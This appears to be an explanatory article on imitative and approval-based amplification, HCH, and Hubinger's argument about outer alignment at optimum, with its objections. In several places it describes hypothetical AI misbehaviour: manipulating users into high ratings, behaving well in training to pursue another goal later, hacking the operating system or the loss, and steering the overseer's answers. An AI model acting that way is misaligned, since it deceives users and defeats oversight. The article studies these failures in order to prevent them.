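# Imitative amplification and the objections to capability amplification

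## Amplification, distillation and HCH

Imitative amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system to answer questions that are too hard for any one person. A human answers questions with the model's help, the model learns to imitate those answers, and the improved model then helps the human answer harder questions. The idea comes from Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the imitative version in 2020. Researchers disagree about whether the end point of this training would be safe and whether training could get anywhere near it.

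"Safe" here mostly means "aligned" in Christiano's sense, which is that a system is trying to do what its operators want. An aligned system can still make honest mistakes, such as misstating the boiling point of ethanol because it has the figure wrong.

### The ceiling on human feedback

Machine learning needs a training signal, some measure of how well the system is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can check who won. For labelling images or driving a car, people can demonstrate the task or judge an attempt. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are "beyond human scale", meaning that no one person can do them or take in enough of the situation to judge whether a machine did them well. A system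 could be trained on whether the economy grew over several years, but with feedback that slow it would learn very little.

Plain imitation does not help with such tasks, because a model that copies people is, at best, about as able as they are. Rewarding the model for answers that people rate highly lets it exceed their ability, but only as far as they can tell good answers from bad ones. Past that point, it is rewarded for whatever looks good. Christiano and his co-authors gave the example of user satisfaction, which may be an adequate measure of long-term benefit to society, but a system that maximises it might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

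Programmers also can't just write the goal down. "Minimise the probability that the bridge falls down" leaves out nearly everything else people care about, and fully specifying human goals would be an enormous project. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, describes the resulting trade-off, in which methods that let a system discover new strategies risk misalignment, while methods that keep it close to known human behaviour limit what it can do.

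### Amplification

In October 2016 Christiano suggested that we might avoid the problem of defining good behaviour by saying how to turn one policy into a better one. A policy is a mapping from inputs to outputs, for instance from questions to answers. Capability amplification uses many calls to a weaker policy, usually coordinated by a human, to implement a better but slower policy.

His example has a question-answering system, A, and a person who may use A for twenty seconds. The question is whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, which A cannot answer. So the person asks A how to measure solubility in water, and A answers that you measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, and A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person compares the two figures and replies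 that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt.

Christiano used "A⁺" to mean the person and A working together. A already had both figures but lacked a plan for using them, which the person supplied. A⁺ is slower than A because it needs three calls to A and a human to make them. Christiano accepted a much larger slowdown in his general statement of the problem, where A takes one second and A⁺ may take a day.

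He thought this easier than building a good policy from nothing, because the designer starts with a policy only slightly weaker than the target and can be as inefficient as the time limit allows. He also conceded that amplification might contain the hardest parts of alignment. How far a chain of such improvements can go became a separate dispute.

### Distillation and the loop

A⁺ is too slow for everyday use, and it retains nothing, so it has to work through the same three questions each time someone asks about salt and sugar. Distillation fixes this by training a fast model to reproduce A⁺'s answers. Once the new model can answer the salt question in one step, a person can use that answer as a small part of a harder problem.

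Alternating the two steps gives iterated amplification, or IDA. With H for the human and A[n] for the model after n rounds, the loop is

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is the same ordinary human throughout, but has better assistants each time. The first model, A[0], answers at random, so H ignores it and works alone. A[1] therefore learns to answer whatever a person can answer unaided in the time allowed.

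One reader of the guest post calculated how many people the model would imitate after each round if H consults two copies of it and A[0] is almost useless. A[1] imitates one person. A[2] imitates a person with two such assistants, which makes three people, and A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1. Ten rounds give 1,023 people and twenty give more than a million. This assumes that each distillation copies its target perfectly.

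In the version that Christiano and colleagues built in 2018, the steps run side by side:

1. H receives a question, puts a subquestion to the model X, reads the answer, and repeats this a fixed number of times before giving a final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from records of these sessions to predict H's subquestions and final answers, which spares H from sitting through every training example.
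3. H′ and X together produce a large stock of questions with answers.
4. X trains on that stock by ordinary supervised learning.

X is trained only on questions and final answers. It is fast because it doesn't have to reproduce the steps in between, but it may reach the same answers by quite different means. Sensible human reasoning behind the training data therefore does not guarantee similar reasoning inside the model.

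The closest precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network suggests moves, a search procedure uses the network many times to look ahead and find better ones, and the network then trains to predict what the search would choose. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. But the rules of Go determine who won, and IDA has no such outside check. The standard for a good answer depends entirely on how H picks subquestions and combines the answers, so if H combines them badly, nothing else in the loop will correct the error.

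Distillation can take two forms. In imitative amplification, the model learns to match the answers a human would give when consulting that model. In approval-based amplification, it learns to produce answers that such a human would rate highly. In both forms, the overseer is the human who supplies the training signal, with or without help from a model.

According to *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, two conditions seem necessary for the loop to produce something both safe and powerful. Both steps must preserve alignment, and at least some people must be able to get arbitrarily far by delegating. The post does not claim that these conditions are sufficient.

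### HCH

Christiano had described the ideal end point of this process in January 2016, before he wrote about capability amplification. In his description, a human named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He credited the idea of a recursive acronym to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who later wrote the best-known critique of the scheme.

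In the notation of the loop,

HCH = Amplify(H, HCH)

so HCH is a fixed point, a policy that a further round of amplification leaves unchanged. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, pictured it as a massive tree of humans consulting one another. The salt question would go to the Hugh at the top, the three simpler questions to three more Hughs, and each of those could pass on questions of his own. (Christiano later defined a stronger variant with freer communication between the copies.)

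The equation alone does not determine a single policy. If Hugh only repeated what the machine told him, any machine would satisfy it. Christiano claimed that repeated amplification converges to essentially one policy under "some simple ergodicity assumptions", which a Hugh who only repeated the machine would violate. That policy is also uncomputable, so training can only approach it. Hubinger noted that imitative amplification reaches HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

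A version of HCH that could be built uses a predictor. For a prediction algorithm P, Christiano defined HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. At each level, the human reads P's predictions and P then predicts the human's response, so a mistake at a lower level can pass upwards into every answer that relies on it. Christiano warned against confusing this with P's prediction of HCH, which is a single prediction of what the ideal tree would say. He expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general but to be easier to implement. It is easier because an experimenter can record how a person responds to a predictor's answers, whereas nobody has ever seen an answer from HCH.

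An argument that HCH is wise or well-meaning therefore does not automatically apply to HCHᴾ. Christiano acknowledged in 2016 that HCHᴾ can be no more capable than P, and guessed that it would probably be less capable. He also did not know whether it would keep reflecting the human's judgement. He saw a tension between hoping for that and hoping that HCHᴾ would match P's capability, because a more guarded human makes the system safer but less capable.

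People also use HCH itself for different purposes. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* (2021) separates three readings of it. One treats HCH as a philosophical ideal of considered judgement, an attempt to say precisely what a person would conclude about a question after looking at it from every side. Nobody can check such an ideal against real cases, so people test it against firm intuitions. Shimi gives an example where it might not fit them, in which an altruistic Hugh ignores a trivial question and replies with something more important, such as a cure for a cancer. That reply might be good for the world, but it is hardly his considered answer to the question.

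HCH can also be read as an alignment scheme, or a partial one, because it provides more instructions than an ideal alone would. People who read it this way assume that HCH would be worth having, and ask how closely a real system could approximate it and what that would require. Under this reading, Shimi included the experiments of Ought, a non-profit that tested whether people can divide up reasoning tasks.

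The remaining reading treats HCH as a model of computation, like the Turing machine. It takes the human as a fixed component with stated powers and asks which problems a tree of such components can solve. The tools of theoretical computer science apply here, though the human is hard to formalise because "cooperative" and "reasonable" are about as difficult to define as good judgement. Keeping the readings separate prevents many misunderstandings. For example, a theorem about what the tree can compute does not establish whether real people in it would behave well, and an experiment in which people split up tasks badly is not evidence that HCH would be misaligned.

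### Loss functions, outer alignment and inner alignment

A loss function measures, as a number, how badly a model did on a training example. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. In imitative amplification, the loss is the average of d(M(Q), Amp(M)(Q)) over questions Q, where M is the model, Amp(M) is a human with access to M, and d measures how far apart two answers are. The distance is zero on every question only when M gives the same answers as Amp(M), which is the equation for HCH again. In approval-based amplification, the loss falls as the human's rating rises.

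Outer alignment concerns the choice of loss function. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines the outer alignment problem as closing the gap between the objective the programmers specify and the goal they have in mind. In 2020, Hubinger put the problem more plainly by asking whether we would like the model if training gave us one that really was trying to optimise for the loss. User satisfaction, used as the loss, does badly on this test. For imitative amplification, the answer depends on whether HCH is aligned.

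Inner alignment concerns the model that training produces. The loss scores behaviour on the training examples, and several different internal goals can earn the same score. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" then score identically. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the objects, as competently as ever. The original definition covers only models that search internally for outputs that score well on their own objective. Hubinger later used the term for the wider question of whether a model is trying to accomplish what it was trained on. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the difference between the loss function and the objective a model follows internally was one of the main distinctions the 2019 paper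 tried to draw. An imitator could fail as the maze agent does, by matching the assisted human on every training question but answering differently from the human on new kinds of question.

### The order of events

Yudkowsky objected to capability amplification before Hubinger made the case for imitation, although people often tell the history the other way round. Christiano published HCH on 29 January 2016 and capability amplification on 2 October. Yudkowsky wrote his objections in March 2018, in response to the guest post on IDA and to "ALBA", an earlier name for Christiano's approach. MIRI published them that year, with Christiano's replies set between them, as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. A discussion forum for alignment researchers began reprinting Christiano's 2016 posts in November 2018, which probably helps to explain the confusion about the order.

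Yudkowsky was criticizing a less specific proposal than the one Hubinger later defended. He complained of "a lot of free variables" in what Christiano might have in mind, and considered exact imitation as only one possibility. In his replies, Christiano used the term "optimization daemons", which Hubinger and colleagues set out to replace in June 2019, in the same paper that distinguished inner from outer alignment. In January 2020, Hubinger argued that there is a strong case for the safety of one specific objective, imitating a human who consults the model, when a model meets it perfectly.

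## The argument that imitating an amplified human is a safe objective

Hubinger's argument depends on being able to describe a perfect imitator before anyone builds one. For imitative amplification, the perfect imitator is HCH, which consists entirely of people. Hubinger thought there was a strong case that people given careful instructions would be aligned, even in enormous numbers. For most other objectives, nobody can describe the perfect model well enough to judge whether it would be safe.

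Yudkowsky had already accepted the one-person version of this. In a critique MIRI published in 2018, he wrote that an exact imitation of a human would be exactly as aligned as that human, which isn't true of a model that learns to win the human's approval. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defended imitating humans against six published arguments that it could lead to extinction. Hubinger's claim goes further, because his model imitates a whole tree of people.

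### Outer aligned at optimum

Hubinger first had to define an aligned loss function. Under a strict definition, if U measures what we really care about, the loss must equal −aU + b for constants a > 0 and b, so that every reduction in loss is a proportional gain in U. He thought this nearly impossible to achieve. Under another definition, a loss is aligned if a particular training procedure that uses it produces aligned models. But this depends on the whole procedure, and he wanted to assess the loss alone.

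His solution was to look only at models with the best possible score. Let X be the set of inputs and A the set of outputs, so that a model is a function M: X → A. A loss function L gives each model a number, and l* is the lowest number that any model can get. Then L is outer aligned at optimum if

every M* with L(M*) = l* is trying to do what we want.

The word "every" makes this a demanding test, because an objective fails if even one model that scores perfectly on it has bad intentions. But the test is lenient about mistakes, since a model only has to be "trying" to do what we want. When a reader asked why the optimal model shouldn't be required to actually do what we want, Hubinger replied that HCH would still make honest mistakes and that he wanted to count it as aligned anyway.

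He also had a practical reason for studying loss functions in isolation. They last longer than other parts of a machine learning system. Researchers have replaced the plain convolutional networks they once used to classify images, but the objective of classifying images correctly works even better with the newer designs. A good loss function might therefore remain useful when the models trained on it change.

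No real model will reach perfect loss, but Hubinger considered what happens there because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail when someone optimises hard for it. Even if a loss gives good results with today's models, a more capable model will push it lower, and may do so with outputs that nobody wants, as with the system in the last section that manipulates users into giving high ratings. If we know that all models with perfect loss are aligned, we at least know that this failure doesn't occur at the optimum itself.

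Hubinger applied this to four ways in which a measure can fail:

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | If the loss is aligned at optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal | The measure and the goal agree in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | Almost impossible |
| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other | Almost impossible |
| Regressional | The measure is the goal plus some error, so the best scores include large errors | Possible before the optimum, absent at it |
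| Adversarial | An agent with another goal exploits the measure | Possible before the optimum, absent at it |

A model that has not reached the optimum might pursue something that only correlates with a low loss, or might behave well during training to pursue another goal later. Hubinger acknowledged that his definition prevents neither. The definition also places no condition on models that come close to a perfect score, so a loss could satisfy it and still give a dangerous model an excellent score.

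### Why zero loss gives HCH

In symbols, the loss from the last section is

L(M) = E[d(M(x), Amp(M)(x))]

where E is the average over training questions x. Assume for now that H always responds in the same way to the same material, and that every question has some chance of coming up in training. The loss is then zero only if M satisfies the fixed-point equation for HCH, M(x) = Amp(M)(x), on every question.

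An example shows why this equation can determine the answers. Suppose H can add two numbers but no more. Given a longer list, H splits it in half, asks M for the sum of each half, and adds the two replies. The question is "What is the sum of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6?"

1. For a list of two numbers, H needs no help. M has zero loss, so it gives H's answers, which are 4 for the first pair, 5 for the second, 14 for the third and 8 for the last.
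2. For a list of four numbers, H asks M about two pairs. M's replies are correct by the first step, so H answers 4 + 5 = 9 for the first half and 14 + 8 = 22 for the second. M must give the same answers.
3. For the whole list, H asks M about the two halves, receives 9 and 22, and answers 31. So M answers 31 too.

In HCH, this question would take seven people, with one at the top, two each adding four numbers, and four each adding a pair. M gives the same answer in one step.

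The general proof has the same form. A question has depth 0 if H answers it alone, and depth at most n + 1 if all the subquestions H asks have depth at most n. Suppose M agrees with HCH on every question of depth n or less, and H gets a question of depth n + 1. H's first subquestion is the same as it would be in HCH, because H hasn't yet seen anything from M. M's reply is also the same, by assumption, so H's second subquestion is the same, and so on up to the final answer. Since M has zero loss, M gives that answer too. By induction, M agrees with HCH on every question whose tree of subquestions is finite.

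The proof shows that M agrees with the humans in the tree, who can be wrong. If H believed that 5 + 9 was 13, M would learn to answer 30.

Real people also vary in how they answer. If H answers 30 half the time and 32 half the time, no single answer from M always matches, and the best one depends on how d measures distance. With squared error, the best answer is 31, which H never gives. The usual loss for language models avoids this by penalising a model more when it assigns a lower probability to the human's actual words. For a fixed human, the penalty is lowest when the model reproduces the human's mix of answers.

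But H reads M's replies before answering, so M can influence the answers it is trained to predict, and could lower the loss by making H more predictable. Hubinger pointed out that a model that optimized for the consequences of its outputs might make them simpler, and so less useful, to achieve this. He hoped to train "myopic" models, which choose each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, regardless of its effects. Part of the solution is to treat H's recorded answers as fixed targets when training M on them, as in ordinary supervised learning.

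Small errors can also accumulate as they pass up the tree, as in HCHᴾ. Suppose M disagrees with Amp(M) on 1% of lists of every length. M then differs from HCH on 1% of pairs. On lists of four, an error can come from either pair or from the last step, so M can differ from HCH on up to 3% of them. This can reach 7% on lists of eight and 63% on lists of 64. People who checked the replies they received might make far fewer errors, but a low average loss is weaker evidence about questions that need a deep tree.

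### When the human only forwards the question

The induction has to start from questions that H answers alone. If H only forwards each question and repeats the reply, like the Hugh who repeated his machine, then Amp(M)(x) = M(x) and every model has zero loss, whether it answers 31, answers 7 or tries to cheat its users out of their savings. This objective is therefore not outer aligned at optimum by Hubinger's definition. Training would not improve the initial model A[0] either, since its random answers already have zero loss.

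No one would knowingly hire such a human, but less obvious versions of the problem exist. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), a reader imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. A model that always gave this answer would have zero loss as long as H always consulted the model, even if H had set out to do the work properly. Christiano agreed that specifying H does not determine what HCH is if the chains of questions need not end. He added that if one of the solutions is bad, someone has to rule it out.

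A solution may also not exist. If H answers a yes-or-no question by asking M the same question and giving the opposite of its reply, no model that always gives the same answer to that question can match H.

A depth budget solves both problems. Each question comes with a number n, and a person who receives it may only pass on questions with smaller numbers. At zero, the person has to answer alone. Every chain of questions then ends after at most n steps, so the induction works for any H who follows the rule. The forwarding human has to answer the last copy of the question unaided, and M learns to give that answer at every level. That answer is unique, although no better than H could have given without M. The universal answer can't arise either unless some person in the tree writes it first.

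H might also pass down the whole chain of questions so far, as one commenter suggested. This would reveal circles, where A depends on B, B on C, and C on A.

The budget limits what the tree can do. Our eight-number list needs a budget of two, which reaches zero at the pairs. The answer may also depend on the budget. For example, the human who contradicts every reply will switch between yes and no each time the budget grows by one. A sensible person's answers might settle as the budget grows, but the induction doesn't prove that they will.

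Another option is to end each call at random with some fixed probability, without asking further subquestions, but that probability may have to be high. If every call that continues asks two subquestions, the tree is certain to stop growing only if the probability is at least one half.

Christiano's "simple ergodicity assumptions" address the same problem. An ergodic random process is, roughly, one whose long-run behavior doesn't depend on where it started. For the amplification loop, this would mean that A[0]'s random answers have no effect after enough rounds. The human who adds pairs meets this condition on lists of any given length. Whatever A[0] answers, A[1] is correct on pairs, A[2] on lists of four, and A[3] on lists of eight. The forwarding human fails it, because A[0]'s answers persist forever. Christiano's assumption therefore depends on how H behaves, while a depth budget enforces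 the same result by rule.

In a footnote, Hubinger added a different condition, which concerns the questions the model trains on. The training data must keep growing during training for the optimum to be exactly HCH. Suppose we train M only on lists of eight numbers, and it answers 5 for every list of four and 10 for every list of eight. H splits each list in half, receives 5 for each half, and answers 10. M's loss is zero, but nearly all of its answers are wrong. Training doesn't correct the error because no training question is a list of four.

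Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the training questions have to cover every subquestion that comes up along the way, as well as the questions people care about. In their experiments, they started with a set of questions that already did this. In a realistic setting, the designer would have to build such a set, and would probably have to extend it as H found new ways to use a better assistant.

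No finite set of questions is enough, because a model could memorise the correct answers and do anything on the rest. Hubinger conceded that the lack of good guarantees for finite data is a problem, but said inner alignment techniques would have to solve it. The argument needs both conditions, because a depth budget wouldn't prevent this memorisation and more data wouldn't help with a human who forwards every question.

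### The comparison with debate

Debate is another proposal for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue before a human judge, and each is trained to win. Debate is meant to stop a model from earning approval with a bad argument that the judge doesn't fully understand, because the other model gains by exposing it.

Hubinger wasn't convinced that debate would work. A false claim can be easier to defend than a true one, for example because it offers fewer points to attack or is more persuasive. But his main objection was that nobody knows what perfect play looks like. To show that debate is outer aligned at optimum, we would have to understand superhuman play in a game where a person judges arbitrary strings of text, and be confident that it was aligned. With HCH, we can at least think about individual people and how they pass messages to each other. The optimum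 of approval-based amplification is also hard to describe, and it is not simply whatever HCH would rate highest, as Christiano had pointed out earlier in Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*.

Knowing that the components are people is useful because we can choose them and tell them what to do. Hubinger hoped that all the optimisation in the tree would then come from the people themselves, and not, for instance, from ideas that spread through it because they are good at spreading. In the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, a 2020 podcast interview, he said another benefit was that designers wouldn't have to work out what is philosophically right before training a system, because they could leave the question to the tree. He thought debate might offer something similar.

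One commenter accepted that imitation might be safer but doubted that the difference was as clear as Hubinger suggested. The people in HCH could search through possible texts for the one they would most approve of. The tree would then contain the same kind of optimisation that worried Hubinger in other schemes, and we would learn little about the result from knowing that it came from "a tree of humans". Hubinger intended to prevent this by telling people, for example, not to "instantiate arbitrary Turing machines", which means carrying out the steps of a program without understanding what it does. The commenter thought that finding rules strict enough to be safe but loose enough to leave the system highly capable might take a lot more alignment work.

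Rules can make debate safer too. Debaters might only be allowed to quote directly from a text that people wrote, or to choose their moves from a fixed library. Hubinger was therefore comparing restricted imitation with unrestricted debate. The commenter agreed with him that imitation is more likely to be safe by default for problems that people can split up and solve without any such search.

### Whether imitation can compete

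A safe method does little good if everyone uses an unsafe one because it's cheaper or more capable. Hubinger divided this problem in two. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals can use it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system can do the work that people want advanced AI to do.

He expected imitation to do fairly well on training because it is a form of language modelling, so techniques that improve language models in general should also improve imitative amplification. The cost of human labour is also lower than it first appears, because M can replace H in some fixed share of the examples, or more often when M is confident.

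Hubinger thought that language, in which he included embedded images and video, was rich enough to train a very capable system for the tasks that matter most at first. He was thinking especially of an advanced system whose main job is to help design its successor. That work consists mostly of reasoning and requires little fine motor control, which he doubted a system could learn well from language.

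Critics also commonly object that imitation treats all examples as equally important, so a model may learn trivial details as thoroughly as crucial steps. Hubinger replied that designers could select the most useful examples during training or give them more weight in the loss. Positive weights leave the optimum unchanged, because the weighted average of the distances is still zero only when every distance is zero. If a model falls short of the optimum, the weights influence which mistakes remain.

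Hubinger thought a system a constant factor more expensive would probably still be acceptable, even in a race with less careful developers. If pure imitation proved too weak, developers could use a trained approximation of HCH as the judge in a debate. They could also infer a reward function from the amplified human's behaviour and train a model to maximise it. The optimum would then no longer be HCH, so the argument from zero loss would not apply.

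The imitator's performance depends on how capable HCH is. If some tasks require a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce, perfect imitation won't produce it either. Hubinger noted that the people in the tree don't have to be typical. It is enough if the trained people who supply the data can always break a task they can't do into easier ones.

The most capable general AI systems are now built on language models, which supports his bet on language. But their developers also train them by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. This rewards any answer that passes the check, whether or not a human with assistants would have given it. A developer who relied only on imitation would have to compete with systems trained both ways.

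### Objections to the definition

Some of the replies to Hubinger questioned whether any loss function could pass his test. Take a model M with a perfect score, and imagine a model M′ that gives the same answers but first hacks the operating system of the computer it runs on. Both models turn the same questions into the same answers, so they have the same loss. M′ is clearly not aligned, so the loss is not outer aligned at optimum. The same argument works against every loss that depends only on a model's answers. (The commenter later allowed for an exception if the loss also depends on something else about the model.)

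Hubinger answered that a model's inputs and outputs should include every channel through which it can affect or be affected by the world. The attack on the operating system is then an output, so M and M′ are different functions. This fixes the definition, but the loss as written above would still give M′ a perfect score, because the distance between two written answers doesn't measure what a program does to the computer around it. We would need a loss that compared all of the model's effects with those of the human, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure them all. Developers would probably have to make sure by other means that text is the model's only output. Even this would not prevent harm entirely inside the computation, such as the mistreatment of simulated minds, which the commenter also mentioned.

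A model might also interfere with the loss itself. According to another critic, the optimal policy for any loss on a real computer is arguably to hack the loss so that it always reads zero. Hubinger would call this a failure of outer alignment, because he considers the ways to hack a loss part of its specification. The critic instead concluded that optimal behaviour can be strange in ways that may not matter in practice, and preferred not to define outer alignment in terms of optimal behaviour.

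Researchers also disagree about whether prediction meets the definition. Hubinger thought that a perfect predictor would have to do something like Bayesian inference with the universal prior, which considers every computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some researchers worry that this prior is "malign", because some of those programs might contain intelligent agents that distort the programs' predictions to influence whoever uses them. Hubinger therefore treated the safety of perfect prediction as a question of outer alignment. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* adopts his definition but argues that many prediction tasks meet it, and that a malign prior is an inner alignment problem. The problem doesn't arise in the ideal case of imitative amplification, because training covers every question and fixes every answer. With finite data, a model has to extrapolate,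 and those predictions could be distorted.

The objection that changed Hubinger's claim most was that it could be made trivially true. He had said that forbidding people to run arbitrary programs might make HCH less competitive but was no reason to doubt its alignment. A reader replied that, in that case, anyone could make HCH aligned by telling the people in it to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Our tree for adding lists of numbers, for example, is perfectly safe but almost useless. Saying that HCH is aligned therefore means little unless we also say how capable it is.

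Hubinger agreed that this was a good point and restated his view that if we give actual people careful instructions, the resulting HCH is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He still preferred to talk about HCH for a particular human rather than for a particular level of competitiveness, because we don't know what "weird things" it might take to reach a given level. But this uncertainty also weakens his argument, because if a highly capable HCH would need strange arrangements that no one can yet describe, it may not much resemble the group of well-instructed people whose alignment he found plausible.

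## Why Christiano and Ought moved from imitation to approval

By the time Hubinger made his case for imitation in January 2020, Christiano and Ought had largely turned to approval-based amplification. They still thought a human with assistants should supervise the model, but they wanted that human to rate the model's answers instead of writing answers for it to copy. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, replied to Hubinger that readers might wonder why, and gave an explanation based on emails he had exchanged in September 2019 with Hubinger, Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought.

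The change was partly one of emphasis. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* introduced the method as a way to specify goals by demonstrating how to split up tasks, "rather than by providing labeled data or a reward function". But Christiano wrote in 2019 that he usually had reinforcement learning in mind for the distillation step. Reinforcement learning tries out answers and makes the ones that score well more likely. Ought's change was clearer. Until March 2019, its participants split up tasks to complete them, which Ought called factored generation. After that, they split up the job of judging finished answers, which is called factored evaluation.

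### One question, two training signals

In the salt and sugar example, the human asks the model M for both solubilities and then writes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Imitative amplification trains M to be more likely to write that sentence. If M writes "about five and a half times" instead, training penalizes the answer, even though it is closer to the actual ratio of 5.6 (two kilograms divided by 360 grams).

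With an approval signal, M produces both answers. The human asks the same subquestions, does the division and picks "five and a half" as the better answer, and training makes M more likely to give answers like that. Human choices between two candidates also train M to answer the subquestions.

The two updates to M's parameters are

imitation: ∇ log p(X*)

approval: R(X) ∇ log p(X)

Here p(X) is the probability that M gives answer X, and ∇ log p(X) is the direction of parameter change that raises p(X) fastest. X* is the answer the assisted human wrote, X is an answer M produced, and R(X) is the assisted human's rating of X. Imitation can teach M an answer it would never have produced, whereas approval only works on answers M already produces sometimes. Christiano expected to start from a model trained by prediction anyway.

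He had described the approval signal earlier, in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. An agent named Arthur always takes the action that he expects Hugh to rate highest after considering it at length. Hugh can take hours and use computers, assistants or Arthur himself. Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both of them, so whichever of them is weaker limits the result. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Amplification is meant to raise the limit set by Hugh's judgment.

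Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to fail in mild ways. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates carelessly, then Arthur, the agent, does half-hearted work and Hugh soon notices. But an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem.

### When the model can't match the human

Christiano's main objection to imitation, as Wei Dai reported it, was that the overseer eventually becomes too capable for the model to imitate. Each round of amplification makes the assisted human more capable, but a model of a given size can represent only so much. At some point, no setting of M's parameters reproduces the human's answers. Training then produces the closest match it can, and the result depends on how closeness is measured.

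Suppose an expert with thousands of assistants writes 2,000-word proofs, and a small model learns to copy them word by word. The model learns to predict most of the words, which are routine, but ten words in each proof describe a clever construction that it can't reproduce. On a new theorem, it might match 1,990 of the 2,000 words and still produce a worthless proof. The model might have managed a clumsy proof that checks forty cases one at a time, but imitation pushes it away from that proof, which would share few words with the expert's. A human rating finished proofs would reject the worthless one and give the clumsy one a good mark.

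Christiano's example was a person who stacks blocks quickly and succeeds 99% of the time. A less capable robot working at the same speed always knocks the tower over. It should go slowly, but the person never demonstrates that. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano called imitation more sensible than it first appears but "ultimately seriously flawed". He later explained that he was thinking mostly of imitating an amplified agent.

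A model that imitates an expert one word at a time also has to predict the expert's next word from the words so far, which Christiano thought might be harder than producing a complete answer of its own. For example, a proof might begin "Let N = 5,040", a number the expert found only after working out the rest.

These points don't contradict Hubinger's argument from zero loss, but they limit its use, because the argument describes a model that matches the assisted human exactly and Christiano thought no real model ever would. One critic replied that a good predictor would still learn every human skill it could, and that wanting the imitator to find its own way of solving the task is just wishing for a safe general AI. That is a fair answer for skills a model can learn one at a time, but not for tasks such as writing a proof, where one missing step makes the whole attempt fail.

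### Why ratings suited Ought's experiments

Ought had practical reasons too. Saunders told Wei Dai that approval was easier to run human experiments with, partly because of the size of the trees. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that completing any interesting task by splitting it up took an extremely large tree of work. Experts could stand in for whole branches, and an adversary could look for a place where the splitting would fail and choose that branch to expand. By then the experiment was already close to factored evaluation.

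Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as it is with a Sudoku. And if experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there's little point in reproducing them through a tree. Ought's last reason was another form of the capacity problem. A demonstration shows the intended behaviour but doesn't rank the alternatives, so an imitator that can't match it needs a separate measure of how close each alternative comes, whereas ratings rank the alternatives directly.

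The savings were smaller than this suggests, since one of Ought's evaluation trees ran for over two months without reaching an answer. Ought expected deployed systems to combine both methods, and Saunders leaned towards imitation where possible.

### Teaching below one's own level

Wei Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify what they teach, as a teacher does for a child. They could raise the difficulty until the model stopped learning well, then lower it and try another way of doing the task. In the proof example, an overseer who saw the model fail at the clever construction would demonstrate the forty cases instead. Wei Dai said he got no reply on this point.

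Christiano had seen years before that finding a way to do a task within the model's abilities may be harder than doing the task, because it can take a deep understanding of what the model can and can't do. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he proposed automating this search. A second model would learn to tell the human's behaviour from the imitator's, and the human would use its output to behave more like the imitator. Christiano thought that approval suits weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, and that imitation suits very powerful ones, which can copy a person. Real systems will probably be very powerful in some respects and subhuman in others, so he hoped to get the benefits of both approaches. But he wasn't sure that the procedure could work.

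Wei Dai also asked what reinforcement learning would add. Christiano replied that he didn't see how a system without it could compete, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. Wei Dai still couldn't see the advantage. People generally use reinforcement learning because nobody can demonstrate the task, because ratings take less work than demonstrations, or because they want to exceed the demonstrator. None of these reasons seemed to apply when an amplified overseer could already demonstrate the task at the desired level. Christiano's answer is a prediction about machine learning in general, and someone who expected imitation to compete with reinforcement learning would have much less reason to give up imitation's safety argument.

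### What a perfect approval-maximiser would be

Hubinger's objection was that approval changes the optimum. In the limit, the model gives whichever answer gets the highest rating from a human who can consult the same kind of model. Researchers sometimes call this max-HCH:

maxHCH(Q) = the answer a that maximises R(Q, a)

where R is the rating given by a human with access to maxHCH. HCH is a tree of people. In max-HCH, each person relies on models that are trying to please other people further down the tree. To show that such a tree is aligned, we would have to understand the behaviour of arbitrary models at every level, each maximising the approval of a different subtree.

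The two trees can still give the same answers. For the list of eight numbers in the last section, the human can check a proposed total by asking for the sum of each half and adding the replies. If those replies are right, the human gives full marks only to 31. The same argument applies to the sums of the halves and the pairs, so max-HCH also answers 31.

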